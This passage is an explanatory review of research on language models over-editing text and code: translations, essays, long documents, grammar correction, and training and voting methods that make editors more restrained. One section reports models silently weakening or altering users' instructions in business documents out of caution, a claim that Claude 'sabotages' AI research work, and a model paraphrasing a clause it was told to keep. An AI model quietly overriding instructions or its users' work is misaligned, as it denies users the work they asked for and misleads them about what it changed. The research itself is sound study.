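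GPT-5.2 edited almost every translation. In one version of the test, it first had to decide whether to keep or edit each of the 200 translations in the sample, and it chose to edit 192. The professionals had left 54 of the 200 unchanged, but GPT-5.2 kept only six of those. The untouched sample needed 28.8 edits per 100 words, while GPT-5.2's versions needed between 34.9 and 37.9, depending on the prompt. The best prompt gave five fixed examples, two of which showed a translation returned unchanged. Examples chosen for their similarity to each sentence gave the worst result, perhaps because they reflected the professionals' inconsistent habits.

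Some of the harm GPT-5.2 appeared to do may be a difference of taste, since the researchers estimated that half of the professional corrections to the literary translations were purely stylistic.

Editing worked better when the translations were bad. On a set that needed 59.2 edits per 100 words, the small Gemma model lowered the figure to 56.9. But it also lowered the figure from 22.9 to 22.2 for translations into Marathi that were about as good as the literary Sinhala ones. Wijesiri and colleagues therefore suspect that the consistency of the training corrections matters more than the quality of the translations. A model can't learn a rule if professionals fix the same kind of phrase in conflicting ways. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

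The experiment also included settings between free editing and pure copying. The probability of any word that wasn't in the nearby part of the machine translation was multiplied by e^−λ before rescaling. With λ = 0 the model edits freely, with λ = 2 such a word keeps about 14% of its original weight, and with a large λ the model only copies.

For the literary translations, the results improved steadily as λ rose, but no setting clearly beat copying. For the bad translations, λ = 2 worked best and lowered the number of edits needed to 55.2. The model had learned some useful corrections there, and the penalty suppressed more of the bad corrections than the good ones.

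Relaxing the penalty where the model was confident made the results worse. On the literary translations, Gemma's average probability was 0.81 for the words it changed correctly and 0.80 for those it changed needlessly, so its confidence was almost no help in deciding which edits to accept.

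## What happens to people's essays and documents

Wijesiri and colleagues could count needless changes because professionals had already settled on a version of each translation. When someone asks a chatbot to improve an essay or draft contract, there is usually no such version, and only the writer knows what the text was meant to say. So researchers have looked for other signs of unwanted change, such as a different conclusion or a number that no longer matches the original.

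### Essays written with a chatbot

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 were light users, who generated none of their text or less than 40% of it with the model. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

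GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot, so random assignment doesn't rule out earlier differences between them and the other participants. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. The questionnaire they filled in beforehand asked about AI and writing habits, not about money and happiness, so the study can't show that the chatbot misrepresented anyone's view. It would be fairer to compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If the light users were no more neutral than the people who wrote alone,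 the increase in neutrality across everyone with access would be about 34%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without a chatbot. Light users' ratings and essays were similar to those of people who wrote without one.

### Revising essays from 2021

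Letting a chatbot write most of an essay is not the same as asking it for an edit, so Abdulhai and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had given each student feedback, and the student had then revised the essay. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revise the same first drafts, with and without the feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They used five instructions:

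| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The name "minimal" is misleading, because a model can rewrite every sentence at the same length and still follow the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far the word frequencies of each revision differed from those of the first draft, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With expert feedback, Claude's revisions averaged 0.476 under the general instruction, but all three models averaged at least 0.57 under the "minimal" one. The results for "minimal" edits are therefore weak evidence about over-correction.

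The grammar instruction is a better test. The researchers measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The grammar edits shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without feedback, and by about three times as much, 0.033 to 0.042, with feedback. A second embedding model gave shifts of about 0.04 and 0.05 for grammar edits by two of the models, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 under the "minimal" instruction.

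Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when they are given expert feedback and asked to edit only the grammar. But the experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so their feedback conflicted with the grammar-only request. Some of the change in meaning may come from following the feedback.

Even so, one grammar edit seriously damaged a student's argument. The student had written that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. It also dropped *perhaps* and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence is grammatical, so a student who checked only the grammar would probably have accepted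 it.

### What a distance between embeddings can show

Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. This works well for detecting a change of subject or a shift that many revisions share. In Abdulhai and colleagues' plots, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' moved further and mostly in one direction. This is reasonable evidence that the models push different writers toward the same kind of essay.

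A shift in the embeddings doesn't show whether the essays now make different claims. An embedding reflects subject, tone and phrasing together, so more formal wording can shift it even when the argument hasn't changed. Reversing a comparison, like the one about perks and cons, may hardly shift it, because most of the words stay the same. The plots also reduce each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two, which hides part of every change.

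Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program compares ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it at all. General measures of similarity, including ratings by GPT-5.4, captured at most 25% of the variance in these scores, so they can miss much of what the programs detect. Essays are harder to break into parts than recipes. For essays, a more direct test would be to have people read either the original or the revision and state what the writer concludes.

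### Less variation between writers

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) worry more about style than content. They analyzed over 880,000 texts, most of them in an observational study of Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. For each month from 2018 to 2023 or 2024, they measured how much the texts varied in writing complexity.

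After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell nearly three times as fast. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped to predict later variance in the stories and abstracts but not in the news. The result for the stories is fragile because it relies on delays of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months. Other changes, such as a change in who posts stories on Reddit, could also have affected both this share and the variance.

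The experimental part gives better evidence about cause. Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 scientific ones, all from before ChatGPT. The originals and the rewrites have the same authors and subjects, so any difference comes from the rewriting. The researchers put the significant reductions in variance at 21 to 50%. These are the approximate changes for two of their instructions:

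| Model | Scientific, rephrase | Scientific, fix grammar | Reddit, rephrase | Reddit, fix grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

Gemini's 16% reduction in variance and Llama's increase were not statistically significant on the main test. Asking GPT-3.5 and Gemini to correct grammar reduced the variance about as much as asking them to rephrase. Some of that reduction could be legitimate, since fixing badly built sentences makes texts more alike.

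Rewriting also removed clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as age and politics from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. The average score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The programs also became more likely to classify writers as older, male and Democratic. Because the programs were trained only on original texts, part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar wording rather than lost information. Some writers may also be glad to reveal less about themselves.

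The two studies seem to disagree about content. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals, and concluded that the core content survived. But their models had no expert feedback asking for better arguments, and without such feedback, the grammar edits that Abdulhai and colleagues studied also changed the texts very little. Both studies rely on embeddings, so neither can rule out that a rewrite reversed a claim but otherwise stayed the same. Most likely, a request to polish a text usually preserves its subject and most of its argument, makes its style more ordinary, and occasionally changes a claim.

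*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* reported a loss of variety in 2023. Essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, repeated more phrases and had less varied key points. *SlopBench* (2026), however, compared models with collections of human writing and found that every model was more diverse than its human reference. The two results are compatible because a model may write varied text by itself and still make different writers sound more like one another.

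None of this shows whether larger models flatten people's writing more than smaller ones. Sourati and colleagues tested one model from each of three companies, and Abdulhai and colleagues did the same with cheaper models. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved the essays least under the general instruction and GPT-5-mini moved them most, but those models differ in far more than size.

### Accidental damage to longer documents

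Laban and colleagues did compare models of different strengths, in a test of longer editing jobs. Each job is a pair of instructions that cancel out. In one, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in order of date. A perfect editor would return the original document. The second step takes place in a new session, so the model can't simply remember the original. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the researchers scored how much of the document had survived, with 100 for a perfect copy:

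| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

The stronger model did better in both the GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 series, so smaller models had no advantage here. Even the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models tested preserved it almost perfectly.

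Most of the damage came from occasional large failures. Round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many others left the document nearly intact. A user who checks the first few edits could therefore come to trust a model shortly before it badly damages a document. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice, while the strongest mostly left it in place but made it wrong, which is harder to spot. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

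These errors are accidental corruption, not over-correction. In repeated code repair, models broke working programs because they treated correct code as faulty. Here the instructions required large changes, and the models failed to preserve all the information while making them. Prompting the models to leave good text alone would probably not help much. The scoring is also a poor measure of over-correction, because it mostly ignores wording changes that preserve the facts.

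### Unannounced changes to instructions

A model can also change what a document commits its user to. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as writing up negotiated payment terms or drafting a staff policy. The models could suggest changes if they kept them separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it.

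Claude Opus 5.5 overrode the instructions on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the next highest at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The gap was widest in human resources, where the two Claude models overrode 67% of the instructions and the others 5%. In law, both rates were higher, at 71% and 20%. AlShikh didn't compare sizes within a model family. Since other companies' strong models had much lower rates, the developer's training choices probably matter more than a model's strength.

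These overrides resemble over-correction to the user, because the model changed terms that were already acceptable, but they probably have a different cause. A model that replaces *lowing* with *blowing* has misread what the writer meant, whereas payment terms in a clear work order are hard to misread. The overrides look more like caution about what the user should be asking for, which would explain why they were most common in sensitive fields such as law and healthcare. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides and, in 75% of cases, got an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a chatbot may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true.

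Anthropic has blamed excessive caution for similar complaints. *Anthropic, Seen by Users as 'Sabotaging' Work, Argues It's Just 'Overcaution'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that some users, including machine learning researchers, believe Claude works against them. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research while the model is in use, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. The complaints may therefore have more than one cause.

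Softening can also depend on the earlier conversation. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), models drafted letters and announcements after a discussion that favored one decision about a job. Of 197 documents, 71 (36%) contained changes the user hadn't requested, many of them apologies or conciliatory phrases. DeepSeek's model altered 28 of its 29 letters about rehiring someone, but only 1 of its 15 announcements that the role would close. A general preference for smoother prose would have affected both kinds of document.

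Telling a model to leave a passage alone doesn't guarantee that it will. *SPLICE* (2026) tested this with a program that uses a language model to improve prompts. One clause in the prompt lowered the score that the program was optimizing, so deleting the clause would raise the score. Without protection, the clause disappeared from 223 candidate prompts and survived word for word in only 1.8% of all candidates. An instruction not to edit the clause stopped the deletions, but the model still paraphrased it in 72.8% of candidates. In a contract, a paraphrase can be enough to change an obligation. Only locking the clause, so that the model couldn't change it, kept it intact every time.

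### What people want from help with writing

Whether a change to an essay is an over-correction depends on what the writer wanted, and there is little direct evidence of what writers want. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them. Perhaps they cared more about the result than about their voice, just as the readers in Sakaguchi and colleagues' study preferred fluent rewrites to minimal corrections. But the heavy users were writing for pay, on a subject they hadn't chosen. They might object if a chatbot made a personal letter sound unlike them.

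People also want different things from a chatbot. Some participants wanted ideas or criticism, some wanted it to finish what they had started, and some wanted the whole essay. Twelve of the 55 with access refused to have it generate any of their text. A manager who has negotiated payment terms presumably wants those exact terms kept, even if they look harsh.

Abdulhai and colleagues propose that a model should produce the text the writer would have produced with more time and effort. Under this standard, a model could fix a clumsy paragraph but not change the conclusion. The standard is hard to apply, because many people ask for help when they can't write the version they want. The study uses each student's own second draft as a stand-in for the ideal, so an improvement the writer would have welcomed but couldn't make counts as a distortion. Showing writers each change and asking whether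 they would keep it would be more direct, as long as they read closely enough to notice when an edit has reversed a comparison.

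## Training and voting methods that make editors more restrained

Developers can make a model more restrained by training it on corrected learner essays, in which annotators have already made thousands of decisions about what to change. This is faster than asking writers to approve every change. Developers can also leave the model as it is and filter its output. Training requires corrected examples and a few hours on expensive processors, but only has to be done once. Filtering can work with any model, but usually requires several outputs, or a second model, for every sentence.

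### Teaching a model to copy

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on about 63,000 sentences from two sets of learner writing, each paired with an annotator's correction. Developers of older systems often removed pairs in which the annotator had changed nothing, because those systems corrected too little. Staruch and colleagues kept these pairs, and in some experiments added more by pairing each corrected sentence with itself.

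For their best model, they first trained on one set of essays, mixing faulty and correct sentences. They then trained on only the faulty sentences from the second set, and finally on only its correct sentences. In that last step, the right answer is always an exact copy of the input. The learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model's parameters, therefore determines how cautious the model becomes. These are results on practice essays for the 9-billion-parameter model:

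| Learning rate in the last step | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 |

A small increase beyond the best value makes the model miss most errors. Staruch and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to search for the best value again for each model and dataset.

On the BEA-2019 test, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 77.4 and the 27-billion-parameter model 78.7. On CoNLL-2014, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one, at 68.9 against 69.2. It may have become too cautious because Staruch and colleagues reused the learning rate that suited the smaller model. Each training run took two to three hours on two high-end processors, or four for the largest model.

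A fine-tuned model also learns from its annotators' oversights. While preparing the data, Staruch and colleagues asked Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to adjust only the spaces in the corrected sentences. It over-corrected by also changing the wording of 6% to 8% of them, but when the researchers checked samples by hand, 72% to 81% of those changes were needed, mostly because an annotator had missed an error. Including these sentences in the training data without Llama 3's changes lowered recall for all three models they tested, by about one point at most. A small part of a fine-tuned model's apparent restraint may therefore come from learning to miss the same errors as the annotators.

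### Specialization and size

In *CoEdIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 on 82,000 edits, each with an instruction such as "Fix the grammar" or "Write this more formally". They report that even the smallest, with 770 million parameters, outperformed general models nearly 60 times its size, and conclude that adding more kinds of instruction helps more than adding parameters.

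However, CoEdIT was compared with weak large models. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, averaged 27.4 across the editing tests without worked examples, slightly below the 27.6 for copying the input unchanged. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved the general models on nearly every task, so part of CoEdIT's advantage came from familiarity with the tasks. Its main grammar test was JFLEG, which rewards fluent rewriting, so the result is weak evidence about restraint.

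A small specialist and a large generalist differ in both size and training. One way to separate the two effects is to compare several sizes of a model after the same training. Staruch and colleagues list results for T5, another Google model, which other researchers had fine-tuned in three sizes. It scored 72.1 on BEA-2019 with 700 million parameters, 73.9 with 3 billion and 75.9 with 11 billion, so size helped once all three were specialists.

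The other way is to compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. Gemma 2 9B scored 59.5 on BEA-2019 when Goto and colleagues prompted it with four worked examples, and 77.4 after Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned it. That gain of almost 18 points is far more than the 4 points T5 gained from a nearly 16-fold increase in size. The choice of model matters too, since the older Llama 2 scored only 72.7 after the same training, despite being larger than Gemma at 13 billion parameters.

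So the small specialists' advantage comes from specialization. Their size makes them cheaper to train and run, but doesn't make them better editors.

### Small models that correct large ones

A small specialized model can also correct the output of a large general-purpose one. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, GPT-3.5 first makes as many corrections as it can. A T5 model with 770 million parameters then receives both the original sentence and GPT-3.5's edit, and writes the final version.

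The researchers trained T5 on two versions of each answer. The first is the annotator's correction. The second keeps the changes that GPT-3.5 and the annotator both made, and restores the original wording everywhere else. From the second version, T5 learns to undo needless changes without also looking for errors that GPT-3.5 missed.

On BEA-2019, the T5 step, which was trained on examples of over-correction, raised precision from 52% to 78% and F0.5 from 54.6 to 75.7, while recall fell only from 69% to 68%. Prompting GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo to do the same job lowered precision and F0.5, even though the prompt told them to avoid over-correction, included a more cautious correction, and marked where the versions differed. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell further than GPT-4o mini's.

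*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) used a 250-million-parameter T5 model to rewrite corrections made by Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The rewriting raised PaLM's F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 from 59.9 to 62.5, while T5 alone scored 59.4. Showing T5 several PaLM corrections instead of one made no difference to the score. T5 needed about 10,000 training examples to match PaLM, and with only 1,000 it did worse.

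Both methods require annotated data and run two models on every sentence, but they don't need access to the large model's parameters, so they work with commercial models.

### Rewards for individual edits

Ordinary preference training gives a model two answers and makes the better one more likely. This is imprecise for editing, because two corrections of a 20-word sentence may differ in only one word. Edit-wise preference optimization, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the reward to individual edits. In Staruch and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way has the highest CoNLL-2014 score, 70.3, but its BEA-2019 score, 75.9, is below those of both sizes of Gemma.

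In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, Li and Wan (2026) train a separate model to rank corrections, giving the edited tokens more weight, and then use its rankings to train the editor. The editor scored 61.3 and 63.1 on two Chinese tests. Generating 16 corrections for each sentence and choosing the best raised the scores to 65.0 and 64.6.

A reward can also follow a fixed rule. *CSRP* (2026), another method for Chinese, calculates how efficiently an editor moves a sentence toward the reference:

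efficiency = (distance from original to reference − distance from output to reference) / distance from original to output

If the original is four characters away from the reference, an editor that makes only the four needed changes has an efficiency of 4/4, or 1. If it also makes four needless changes, the output is still four characters away from the reference, so its efficiency is 0/8, or 0. An editor that makes only two of the needed changes gets 2/2, which is also 1, so efficiency alone would favor excessive caution. The reward therefore also depends on how much of the original distance the editor removed.

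When a sentence is already correct, the model gets +2 for returning an exact copy and −2 for changing anything. The researchers credit this rule with most of the drop in needless changes to such sentences.

*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) combines a penalty for excessive edits with a model that writes a short program of edits, which software then applies to the text. Because the model doesn't have to write out the whole document, it has fewer opportunities to miscopy the parts that were fine. It also trains on clean passages for which the right program makes no changes.

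### Voting on edits

Goto and colleagues leave the model's parameters alone and use its inconsistency to filter its edits. They expect a model to fix a clear grammatical error in much the same way each time, but to vary its optional rewording. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate eight corrections of the same sentence, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Compare each correction with the original and split the differences into separate edits.
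3. Count how many of the eight corrections contain each edit.
4. Apply the edits whose count reaches a threshold to the original sentence.

In one of their examples, a learner writes that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling" once "the semester start". They filtered Llama 3.1 8B's corrections with thresholds of 2, 4 and 7. The results show roughly how many votes each edit must have received:

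| Edit | Votes out of 8 | Kept at 4? | Kept at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* to *starts* | 7 or 8 | Yes | Yes |
| *can not* to *can't* | 4 to 6 | Yes | No |
| *beach* to *the beach* | 4 to 6 | Yes | No |
| *travelling* to *traveling* | 4 to 6 | Yes | No |

The model's single most likely answer also contained irrelevant text after the sentence. Even a threshold of 2 removed this text, because no two samples contained the same irrelevant text.

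The annotator made two corrections, *start* to *starts* and *get away from* to *get over*. If each change counts once, raising the threshold from 4 to 7 increases the sentence's F0.5 from 0.28 to 0.83. The voting method misses the second correction at every threshold, though many editors would consider *get away from* acceptable.

A high threshold also removes good corrections. If a change needs seven votes from eight independent samples, a correction that the model makes 95% of the time has a 94% chance of passing, and one that it makes 80% of the time has a 50% chance. A needless change that it makes 60% of the time has about an 11% chance, but one that it makes every time will always pass.

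Voting had the largest effect on web pages, which contain fewer errors than learner essays. Each cell below gives F0.5, followed by precision and recall in brackets:

| Model and text | Most likely output | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, web pages | 33.0 (29, 64) | 42.7 (41, 52) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web pages | 22.9 (20, 62) | 36.9 (38, 33) |
| Qwen3-8B, web pages | 38.5 (36, 54) | 42.9 (42, 47) |
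| Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 59.5 (58, 64) | 64.0 (65, 60) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BEA-2019 | 54.0 (52, 62) | 63.1 (67, 52) |
| Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019 | 56.3 (55, 63) | 68.7 (74, 54) |

For web pages, requiring all eight votes worked best, but only about 40% of the unanimous edits matched the reference. Some of the others may have been valid, though agreement among samples mainly shows that a model is consistent, not that it is right. Similarly, in the Sinhala translation study, a model's confidence was little help in telling good edits from needless ones.

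Some of the gain also comes from choosing a more typical output. When Goto and colleagues picked the whole correction that agreed best with the other seven, Qwen3-8B scored 66.2 on BEA-2019. Voting on separate edits added only 2.5 points. For Gemma and Llama, choosing a whole correction didn't help.

Results in the other six languages were less consistent. The table shows scores before and after voting, measured by overlap with the reference for Hindi and Romanian and by F0.5 for the other languages.

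| Language | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 68.5, 73.3 | 50.8, 61.6 | 59.6, 63.9 |
| German | 56.5, 52.8 | 54.4, 53.7 | 55.5, 48.7 |
| Ukrainian | 40.3, 42.5 | 9.2, 22.0 | 35.8, 38.0 |
| Korean | 35.6, 38.3 | 24.3, 25.2 | 29.5, 27.1 |
| Hindi | 63.1, 70.2 | 60.5, 71.4 | 66.0, 70.6 |
| Romanian | 87.1, 86.4 | 56.2, 63.4 | 78.2, 63.5 |

Scores rose in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Recall fell in all 12 comparisons that measured it, by between 3 and 19 percentage points.

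Goto and colleagues suggest that voting helps most when a text needs few corrections. The German sentences needed the most, 2.8 word changes on average, while the Ukrainian and Hindi ones needed about one. Czech doesn't fit this pattern, since its sentences needed 2.3 changes and all three models improved. The number of errors also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B's precision fell in German. Perhaps some German corrections need two linked edits, such as deleting a verb in one place and inserting it in another. If only one edit gets enough votes, the result is worse than both the original and the full correction.

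Voting is also useful for people who don't want to spend time refining a prompt. Across ten prompts, it raised Gemma 2 9B's average score on practice essays from 43.9 to 50.7 and reduced the standard deviation from 2.6 to 1.2. It requires eight outputs for every sentence, though four were nearly enough for learner essays. Voting needs no training, but Goto and colleagues used annotated essays to choose the threshold, and a user without such essays would have to guess it.

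Voting can still help a model that has already learned restraint. It raised the BEA-2019 score of a model trained with edit-wise preferences from 73.3 to 74.6, though the model's score on web pages fell slightly, from 43.6 to 43.4. Goto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting didn't improve this model.

### Training for small code repairs

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce over-editing in code. They planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in four ways:

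| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | The known repair of each program |
| Filtered supervised training | The three smallest working repairs among eight of its own attempts |
| Preference training | Its smallest working repair, preferred over its largest |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for 16 attempts at each program |

The score in reinforcement learning depends on both correctness and size:

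reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests
reward = −0.2, if it fails

A working repair as small as the known one scores 0.1, and one with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than a failed one; a working rewrite with an excess of 0.39, for example, would score −0.29. Training then makes attempts more likely if they scored above the average for the same program.

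Zhu and colleagues tested the models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping *min* with *max* or *break* with *continue*. The last column gives scores on a separate test of general coding ability, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Repaired, familiar bugs | Repaired, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
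| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model given supervised training fixed nearly all the familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the programs with new ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model had learned to reverse only particular kinds of damage. Its tiny amount of unnecessary editing on new bugs is misleading, because the figure covers only the minority of programs it repaired.

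Preference training repaired about as many new bugs as reinforcement learning, but with nearly twice the excess. With eight attempts per program instead of 16, reinforcement learning still repaired 76.3% of the programs with an excess of only 0.030, so its larger number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

The penalty for large edits was essential. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model repaired 73.5% of the new bugs with an excess of 0.189. Adding a complexity penalty to the edit-size penalty tripled the excess to 0.151. Zhu and colleagues think complexity is too crude a measure for repairs this small.

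The restraint also carried over to bugs that people had made in Java, although the training used only planted bugs in Python. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs repaired barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the repair rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. Because the repair rates are so low, these averages come from a small number of successful repairs, probably of the easier bugs.

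Training the smaller model for 100 steps took about three hours on eight high-end processors. The method also needs programs with tests, which makes it harder to apply to essays.

### Preference or missing ability?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference a model can learn rather than a new coding skill. They base this partly on an experiment with adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter's rank limits how complex its changes to the model can be. At rank 64, the highest they tried, an adapter repaired 79.7% of the new bugs with an excess of 0.051, almost the same as training the whole model. At rank 1, the excess was 0.166, so a very simple adjustment was not enough.

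The adapter result is only moderate evidence that the model could already make small repairs, because an adapter can also teach new skills. Reinforcement learning provides a better argument, because it rewards repairs the model produced itself, so the model must already have been able to make at least some small ones. In a separate experiment with one bug per program, training cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 but raised the repair rate only from 74.5% to 75.3%, so the model became more restrained without becoming much better at fixing bugs.

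In grammar correction, training seems to do more than make a model less willing to edit. The last step of Staruch and colleagues' training does seem to have that effect, since precision rises as recall falls. But fine-tuning raised both. With a prompt and four examples, 58% of Gemma 2 9B's changes on BEA-2019 were right, and it fixed 64% of the errors. After fine-tuning, 80% of its changes were right, and it fixed 69% of the errors. A model that had only become less willing to edit would have fixed fewer errors, so this one must also have learned more about which phrases annotators correct and how.

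Part of that knowledge may be convention, such as when to add a comma, and a prompt can sometimes supply it. With prompting alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a point of the best fine-tuned Gemma on BEA-2019, while Qwen3-8B, with a prompt refined for it in the same way, remained almost 10 points behind. A strong model may therefore need little more than clear instructions on what to leave alone, while a small one may also have to learn to recognize the errors.

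## Deciding when and how to use a model as an editor

Training and voting reduce the needless changes models make but never eliminate them. So whether a model is worth using as an editor depends partly on the text, especially on how much of it needs correcting.

### The break-even rule

The threshold for repeated code repair treated fixing one program and breaking another as equally important, but a user may care more about one than the other. If a share q of the inputs is faulty, editing pays when

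q × repair rate × value of a repair > (1 − q) × damage rate × cost of damage

If breaking a correct input costs as much as repairing a faulty one is worth, this reduces to the earlier threshold:

q > damage rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

Wang-Lin and colleagues provide rates to try this on. In runs that began with a faulty program, with the model always choosing its most likely output, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a repair rate of 0.101 and a damage rate of 0.073 when it rewrote the whole program. When it replaced one passage at a time, the rates were 0.023 and 0.261. The table gives the share of programs that must be faulty before editing pays, under three assumptions about the damage:

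| Kind of edit | Damage costs as much as a repair is worth | Damage costs five times as much | Tests catch and undo nine tenths of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 42% | 78% | 7% |
| One passage | 92% | 98% | 53% |

These rates are averages over repeated, unsupervised edits by a small model from 2025, so they illustrate the rule but are weak evidence about current models. They also depend on which programs the model was editing. The earlier threshold for whole-program edits was 62%, not 42%, because it used the damage rate from runs that began with correct programs. That rate was higher, probably in part because any correct program in the other runs was the model's own repair, and a model may be less likely to change its own solution. The 62% threshold is the better choice for a program that a person wrote.

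*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same boundary and shows how quickly it rises as the input gets cleaner. The repair rate has to be more than 3 times the damage rate if 75% of the inputs are already correct, and more than 19 times if 95% are. At 95%, an editor that breaks more than about 5% of correct inputs does net harm even if it repairs every faulty one.

The rule treats each input as either correct or faulty, which suits programs better than essays. An editor can fix a verb and needlessly replace a noun in the same sentence. For prose, it makes more sense to count the errors fixed and the needless changes separately, and to decide how many needless changes to accept for each correction.

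### Testing an editor first

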